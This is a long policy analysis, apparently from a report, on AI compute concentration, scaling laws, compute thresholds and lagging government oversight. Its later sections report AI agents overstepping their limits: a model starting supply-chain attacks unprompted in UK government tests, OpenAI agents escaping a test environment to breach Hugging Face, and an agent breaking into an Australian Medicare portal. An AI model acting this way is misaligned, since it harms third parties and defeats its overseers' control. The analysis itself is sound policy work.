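Governments have fallen far behind companies. In 2019 the most powerful machine in the dataset was Summit, at the American government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, more than 50 times as fast. The best company machines improved 2.7-fold a year and the best public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap widened by about 40 per cent a year. Some governments now support national data centres, and Nvidia says that such "sovereign AI" projects brought in 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of these data centres. A public body that wants to run experiments at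 the scale of a frontier developer will often have to rent chips from companies it is supposed to oversee.

### Supply

The usual measure of how far a few firms dominate a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, multiplied here by 10,000:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. A firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 8,100, and the rest of the market can add at most 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

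*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) applies the index to each stage of AI production, using figures as of July 2026. It is a working paper by a single economist and has not been peer reviewed, though he has published the data and code. It finds that concentration rises steeply from the models back towards the machines that make the chips. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a working chip, and lithography prints the circuits.

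| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one of three makers) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

The index for cloud services uses revenue from all kinds of computing, so it is a rough guide to how concentrated the ownership of AI chips is. Epoch AI's ownership data allow a direct check. Google's 25 per cent share contributes 625 points. If the other four hyperscalers divided their 46 per cent equally, they would add about 530, for a total near 1,150. An uneven division would raise the total somewhat, but the increase is limited because none of the four owns more than Google. Five companies can therefore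 own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute without making ownership highly concentrated by the American standard.

Nvidia stands between the cloud companies and the chip factories. Akimitsu attributes 86 per cent of AI processors to a single firm and calculates no concentration index, but that share alone would contribute about 7,400 to one. The 86 per cent looks too high as a share of all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Akimitsu's figure probably leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. With those chips included, the index would be about 4,600. Nvidia would still dominate, but Google at least would have a substantial alternative.

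Even in a highly concentrated market, suppliers cannot always hurt buyers much by raising prices. Akimitsu shows that a small rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, but a chip needs so little that doubling the price would hardly change what the chip costs. The danger is that China withholds gallium, as it did when it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Memory, by contrast, makes up a large part of what cloud companies spend, so the only three firms that supply it can hurt buyers through price alone, as the 2026 shortage showed.

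### Is concentration among AI developers overstated?

Akimitsu argues that public debate focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. By his measure, a dozen companies compete to supply frontier models and none has a fifth of the market, while the severe bottlenecks are in manufacturing and minerals, where competition authorities have little reach. A concentration index based on how many frontier models each developer released in 2025 shows even less concentration, at about 490. Epoch AI similarly finds that the five leading developers probably use less than half of the world's compute.

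Akimitsu is persuasive about manufacturing but much less so about the models. His usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Its customers want to switch between models, and its figures leave out anyone who goes straight to ChatGPT. Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July. That share is hard to believe for the whole market, since OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is only a proxy. The problem with counting releases is that a minor model counts for as much as the most capable one in the world.

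The answer also depends on how the market is defined. If it includes only the five developers in Epoch AI's data, their shares of compute give an index of about 2,200, although any market of five firms scores at least 2,000. This narrower group is usually the relevant one for oversight, because smaller companies cannot yet afford the largest training runs. Akimitsu also cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who find that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market towards fewer firms. The model market may be more competitive than critics say but still have very few companies at the frontier.

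Computing power is concentrated in a few countries by any measure. In Akimitsu's 2025 data, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of at least 4,000. He reports that the index rose to more than 5,500 in 2026, but that figure is based on only 23 models.

### Few parties to oversee, each with more power

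Sastry and colleagues listed concentrated supply as one of the properties that make compute governable, and the ownership data partly support them. An authority trying to find most AI chips could start with five companies, all of them American. This concentration is most useful to the American government. The European Union hosted only about 50,000 of the H100-equivalents that Pilz and colleagues recorded, so European authorities depend more on companies that want to sell in Europe and on cooperation from Washington.

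Each party is also harder to confront when there are so few. A regulator can more credibly threaten to shut down one of hundreds of small cloud companies than Google, which owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and rents part of it to businesses that a closure would hurt. If one hyperscaler refused to cooperate with a voluntary register of chips, the register would miss a large share of them. Akimitsu also cites research by the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

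Governments that hold a bottleneck have the same kind of leverage over other governments, as China's gallium ban showed. Akimitsu recommends that countries respond by building alternative sources of supply. That would make them less vulnerable but leave more suppliers for compute governance to cover. The conflict between security of supply and governance is most direct at stages with a single dominant firm, where a second packaging company or lithography maker would help buyers but weaken any control that relied on the first.

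For now that conflict is mostly theoretical. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

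## Whether more compute means more danger

Concentrated computing power is a safety problem only if more of it makes AI more dangerous. For that to be true, extra compute must make models more capable, and greater capability must make serious harm more likely. Researchers have measured how compute affects capability for years, mostly through the errors models make when predicting text. Measurements of how capability affects harm are recent and cover only a few kinds of harm.

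### From compute to prediction error

The best-known formula for the first link comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

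L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

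The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the equation again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed, and that rounding had made the errors worse. Their corrected version is

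L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between size and data. Training compute is about 6ND, so a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on. Substituting D = C/(6N), where C is the compute budget, and finding the lowest point of the curve gives the condition

aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best model size and the best amount of data grow at almost the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should multiply each by about √10, or 3.2. The table shows the corrected equation's results for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, and for a model with ten times its compute.

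| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 3 per cent. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. But the extra compute eliminates a third of the loss that further training could remove.

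Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and that each step brought an obvious leap in quality. According to the corrected equation, using 70 times as much compute removes a little over half of the avoidable loss. This figure is only a rough guide to the GPT models, because their developers did not divide compute between model size and training data as the equation recommends.

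### What a lower error says about ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it ordinary, so it cannot show which particular skills have improved. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a common way to get from loss to the score on a task. Researchers first predict the loss and then convert it with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form,

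accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(M − L))),

where M is the loss at which a model gets half the answers right and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 60 and M lies halfway between the two losses in the table. The smaller model then scores 17 per cent and the larger one 83 per cent. On a harder task, with M lower by 0.1, the smaller model scores almost nothing and the larger one about 1 per cent. The same reduction in loss can greatly improve one skill and leave another apparently unchanged. A developer that has not yet seen any success on a task has little data from which to estimate M, so it is hard to predict when a new dangerous skill will appear.

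Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies in which task scores level off while loss keeps falling, and some tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Caputo (2025) still judges, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that loss tracks practical ability reasonably well across many economically valuable tasks. Both can be true, since a relationship that holds for most tasks can fail for the few that matter most to safety.

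Chinchilla also shows that two models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. DeepMind trained it with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but used a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. This change raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, by more than 7 points, to 67.5 per cent.

Developers now often depart from the Chinchilla proportions on purpose. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on almost 39 tokens per parameter. Some of the training compute for such a model goes toward making it cheaper to run, so the total slightly overstates its ability.

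### From capability to harm

A capable model does harm only if somebody misuses it or it acts against its operator's wishes, and only if other defences fail. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two reasons to expect that risk will still rise with capability. Many skills are as useful to attackers as to defenders. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so each failure affects more people.

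Computer security offers the clearest measurements, because testers can have a model attempt a whole attack in a simulation and count its successes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did this with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A supply-chain attack reaches victims by tampering with software they install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, against targets that were outside its assignment and that nobody had asked it to attack. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

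That is more than a fourfold increase, but the rate reflects both how able a model is to complete the attack and how readily it starts one unprompted. Both are dangerous, but only the first is a capability. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were also off during the tests, so the results describe what the model does without that protection. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

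OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra's abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical for cyber risk, the highest level in its rules on dangerous capabilities. It had never given a model that rating before, and had first treated one as High, the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI was judging its own product. The rating led it to restrict access to Astra's full cyber abilities, which presumably costs it some sales, but the rating also advertises how powerful the model is.

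Such ratings measure ability more directly than risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the levels OpenAI had called "risk thresholds" were capability thresholds, because they described what a model could do but not how likely harm was. A Critical rating doesn't measure how many attackers will get hold of the model or how quickly defenders will use the same abilities to repair their software. Real incidents can help answer those questions. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

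Evidence from biology is much less alarming. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They found no statistically significant improvement on the main outcome they had chosen, meaning that any advantage for novices with AI help was small enough to be due to chance.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models as capable as Astra, and a result of this kind can't rule out a modest benefit. It is still better evidence about real danger than a written exam, because the participants had to do the work themselves. A similar trial with 2026 models would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

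The two fields probably differ because a cyberattack takes place entirely inside computers, while making a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. An AI developer can improve a model's cyber skills by buying more compute, without any of those things. For biology, claim 2 still depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge that a model can supply.

None of these studies isolates the effect of compute. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol probably differ in data and training methods as well as in compute, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. The argument that compute drives dangerous skills therefore depends on combining general studies of scaling with tests of finished models.

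### Compute after and around training

Most studies of scaling concern pre-training. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have used it to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

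Caputo described the shift towards reasoning in January 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models were using about 15 trillion. At Chinchilla proportions, a model trained on 20 times as much text would need about 400 times the compute, so developers were far from running out. A shortage of good text is a more plausible explanation.

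Running a reasoning model for longer also turns compute into ability. The model can work through more steps in a single attempt, or make many attempts and pick the best or most common answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that accuracy often rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains take more and more compute.

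Repetition matters even without any method for choosing the best attempt. If each run has a probability *p* of producing an attack, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the UK institute's measured rates, two runs of Astra would have a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one attack, and eleven runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 51 per cent chance. An older model can therefore be as dangerous as a newer one if it is run often enough. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

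The chips used to train a model can also run many copies of it. Meta got about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s from the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Running that model takes about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the same cluster could in principle process about 8 million tokens a second, enough for more than 160,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training it, but even a tenth of the training efficiency would allow 16,000 copies. A developer whose model can attack networks effectively therefore has enough compute to attack thousands of them at the same time.

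Developers also use compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, used 400 training runs to show other developers how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that adopting their result reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 to 4. If AI systems come to do much of this research themselves, extra compute could speed up the search for better methods as well as the training that uses them.

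### The objection that compute predicts risk poorly

The best-known case against using training compute as a guide to risk is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, because better methods let smaller models do what only larger ones could do before. She also argued that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it after training, which training compute doesn't measure.

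According to Transformer, Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. A rule covering only models with at least as much pre-training compute as GPT-4.5 would have missed GPT-5. Transformer also reported that Epoch AI researchers expected the trend towards larger pre-training runs to resume with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. Even so, it shows that a company can improve its best model for at least one generation without increasing pre-training compute.

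Improvements made after pre-training can require little compute relative to their effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for particular uses, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, with 14 per cent the highest figure they knew of. They therefore recommended counting only pre-training compute. That advice was reasonable while later stages used little compute, but it becomes harder to defend as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

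Algorithmic progress weakens the link further every year, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Published estimates of its speed range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a range of 2- to 6-fold. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things, since better data and post-training can raise a test score without lowering the pre-training loss.

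If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is

t = ln 10 / ln g.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years. The same reduction will take about 1.3 years at 6-fold a year and less than seven months at 60-fold.

The highest estimate cannot describe a general and lasting trend. Sixty-fold progress a year for three years would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4 from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 9 × 10^19. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could complete that training in under three days, which is far beyond anything developers have demonstrated. Particular skills might improve 60-fold a year for a short period, but a rate of 3- to 6-fold fits better with how slowly training has become cheaper.

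Chips also improve. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, 3-fold annual algorithmic progress cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or about 900 over five years. That is close to the thousandfold reduction that CNAS projected in 2024. Before 2030, many smaller companies could therefore afford a capability that only the richest can afford today.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further than Hooker. He argues that longer reasoning, software that lets a model use tools, and smaller models that run on consumer hardware together mean that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. In his hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasoned for longer when in use. Training compute clearly isn't the only cause of capability, but a hypothetical example doesn't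 show that longer reasoning can replace 99 per cent of that compute.

A separate problem is that some models use a lot of compute but pose little risk, while others use little and pose a high risk. Heim and Koessler accept this, and Sastry and colleagues made the same point about specialised models. Better scaling laws would not solve the problem, because a small model trained to design toxins could be more dangerous than a general-purpose model trained with a thousand times the compute.

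### Whether new dangers still appear first at the largest scale

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, even though it is a crude measure of risk. Testing a model's capabilities gives better evidence but costs more, and developers can do it only once they have a model to test, whereas they can estimate training compute before training begins. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in 2024, added that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in the largest models, and regulators could look for them there.

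This reply is compatible with rapid algorithmic progress. The developer with the most compute can use better methods too, and often discovers them. If a new method makes everyone's compute three times as effective, smaller developers can match today's leading model sooner, but the leader also moves ahead.

The largest developers may even gain more than the rest from better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the benefit of the Chinchilla result at a factor of 1.75 for models with as much compute as GPT-2 and 4 for models with as much as PaLM, a much larger Google model. A better method therefore need not close the gap between large and small developers, though this single example does not show that algorithmic progress usually favours scale.

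A follower that always has a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about ten months behind if both increased their compute 5-fold a year and both benefited at once from 3-fold annual algorithmic progress. The follower's effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, so it would match the leader's present capability after ln 10 / ln 15 years. If the follower's compute did not grow, it would need 2.1 years. Secrecy about new methods would lengthen both delays, while copying would shorten them, for instance if the follower trained on the leader's answers.

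GPT-5 is the main difficulty for the reply, since it surpassed a model that had used more pre-training compute. However, OpenAI built both models, and its total computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, the year it released them. It had much more compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, even though it used less of it to pre-train GPT-5. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against using training compute to rank models, but it is consistent with new capabilities appearing first at the companies that have the most compute overall.

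Astra fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's median estimates show that OpenAI had more total compute than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025. But the largest training run known in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, whose developer had the least total compute of the five. This is weak evidence because companies rate danger on different scales, Epoch AI's ranges for the leading developers overlap, and Astra's training run may have been larger than Grok 4's.

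The reply holds best for general-purpose models and for the period just after a new capability appears. Authorities then have a good chance of seeing the danger early by watching the few developers with the most compute. Within a year or two, many more developers may be able to build a model with the same capability, and the amount of compute used to train it will be a much weaker indicator of whether it is dangerous. Legislators who choose a fixed limit have to decide which of these periods it should cover.

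## Why oversight falls behind

Watching the few developers with the most compute helps a government only if it can find out what they are doing and act in time. Claim 3 of the argument is that governments usually can't. They learn late what happens inside the companies, take years to pass a law and bring it into force, leave small agencies to apply it, and sometimes undo their predecessors' work. These delays have different causes, so a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

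### What governments learn, and when

Companies train, test and use new models internally before they release them, often without the safeguards they add for the public. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to give the government up to thirty days of access before a wider release, but by then training and much of the testing are over. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 happened during such internal work.

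One was the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and then broken into Hugging Face's live systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack.

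OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. Ten days from the start of an intrusion to a public explanation is quick for a data breach, but this attack lasted only three days. Gao Ya (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the European Union had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

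The other incident took much longer to surface. On 18 June, American time, an agent that OpenAI was testing on questions about medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Other dates here are in Canberra time.

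| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
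| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to a mailbox that takes security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called that unacceptable and said the company had taken far too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI said the gap between August and September was due to the need to check the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents breached Medicare systems*.

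Albanese's complaint concerns the period of at least 29 days when OpenAI knew about the break-in but said nothing. A duty to report within two weeks of discovery would have brought the email forward by about two weeks. It would not have shortened the largest part of the delay, the roughly 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. More compute lets a company run more agents, so there is more agent activity to check.

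The Australian government did not notice the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the official investigation would also look at why government systems had missed it. OpenAI began its review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so without that attack the Medicare break-in might have stayed hidden for much longer. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say how many more there have been.

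The damage in Australia was slight. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records, and ministers described the impact as relatively minor. The case is good evidence that information travels slowly, but it does little to show that the delay did harm. A more destructive intrusion would probably have drawn attention sooner.

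A report on training compute would not have revealed either incident. The governments lacked information about what agents were doing during tests. They could have used compute figures to identify which companies to ask, but they would still have needed a right to ask about internal testing, and the companies would have needed to know the answer.

### From proposal to enforcement

A government that knows about a danger may still lack the legal power to act. The table shows when three AI laws were introduced and when an authority could first penalise a company for breaking them. The European Union's AI Act appears twice because its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a different timetable from its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications.

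| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties begin | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | With the duties |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

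Illinois has followed California's model with a law of its own, SB 315.

The European Commission's proposal of 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and in December 2023 they agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties attached to it 32 months later. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows over that period by

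g^(32/12).

At 3-fold growth a year, this comes to about 19-fold, and at 5-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020, to about 73-fold. Both figures are extrapolations rather than measurements. Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase near the low end of that range.

Because growth compounds, halving the delay to 16 months would cut the growth during it by more than half, to its square root, a factor of 4 to 9. California's SB 53 took only a year from introduction to taking effect, enough time for 3- to 5-fold growth. But legislators had a head start from a stricter bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counted from that bill, California took 23 months.

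Growth alone does not make a threshold obsolete, since Grok 4 is above 10^25 FLOP just as GPT-4 was. But during the wait, the EU lost the chance to enforce its rules on several generations of models while they were new. The duties formally applied for the last twelve of the 32 months, but Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. Both of the summer's incidents took place before then.

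Even a duty that only required AI companies to publish a document seems to have had limited effect while nobody could penalise them. In late August the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of them went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. Some of these companies may still have had time to comply, because the Act gives developers of older models until August 2027.

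In 2026 the EU also amended the Act to postpone the start of its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The same amendments ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators can evidently set a short deadline when they agree on the harm. They did not change the timetable for the most capable general-purpose models, so the postponements are better evidence about the Act as a whole than about its compute threshold.

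National governments have been late as well. Each member state had to name a single point of contact for enforcement by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who theirs was, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service that Gao cites. These authorities mainly supervise uses of AI, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of frontier models.

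### People and money

Legal powers are of little use to an agency that cannot test a frontier model or judge what its developer reports. Three public bodies do most of this testing and assessment in Western countries.

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About eight times the US center's annual budget, more than three times its staff, and an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
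| EU AI Office | 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines |

The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes an agency without a permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. In November, two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House,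 although the center is part of the Commerce Department.

The center's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. A bill before the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center needs more money. He told Congress that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at a private company.

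Britain is expanding its institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million without saying how many years it covers, so it cannot simply be added to the annual budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the government is also setting up a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. The announcement came within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a new public body, but the unit still has to be set up.

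Critics often compare sums like these with what the companies spend. The four largest hyperscalers plan about $730 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, or roughly $73,000 for every dollar the American center receives. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares Britain's announcements with the more than $12 billion that Anthropic spent on its operations last year. The extra £120 million is about 1.3 per cent of that spending.

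Such ratios prove little by themselves, because an agency's workload depends on how many developers it oversees, how many models they produce and how hard each one is to test, not on how much companies spend on chips and buildings. When memory prices rose in 2026, the hyperscalers' spending rose with them and the ratio worsened, although there were no more models to examine. A ratio also can't show whether a center with $100 million would be adequate or still far too small.

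If the AI Office's safety team concentrated on the five developers with the most compute, it would have seven or eight people for each. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended roughly this approach to Soares, on the grounds that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement. Seven specialists could read a developer's safety reports and ask pointed questions, but they could hardly repeat its tests on several new models a year, especially as they would have to find the compute. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

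An agency's influence matters as much as its size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department used its export powers to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. The center appears to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers fought over among themselves. In their reports on new models that season, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American center with none. The British institute has no legal powers over developers either, but its staff have close ties to the intelligence services and the prime minister's office.

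Money and legal authority are therefore in different places. Britain has the better-funded testers, but most frontier developers are American and give its institute access voluntarily. The EU can demand access but has few people to use it. The United States has jurisdiction over the companies but has given its specialists little money and no authority.

### Political reversals

American policy has also changed direction, which none of the timetables above allows for. A president can issue an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it in a day. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his return to office. The requirement ended just as it was about to become useful, because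 Grok-3, the first model known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month.

Since then the federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI in its place. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding. The order exempted certain subjects, including child safety. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month, and California's law took effect on schedule a few weeks after the order, so the pressure has not stopped the states. It may have made some more cautious, but there is no way to count how many bills it deterred.

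Kratsios defended the order before Congress in January 2026, arguing that a patchwork of state laws favours the largest technology companies because they can best afford to comply (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). That is a fair point about rules that apply to every business using AI. It is much weaker against laws like SB 53, which are aimed at the few developers that train frontier models and already employ large legal teams.

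The industry has funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged up to $200 million to political committees that campaign for candidates who favour rapid AI development. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports pro-regulation candidates.

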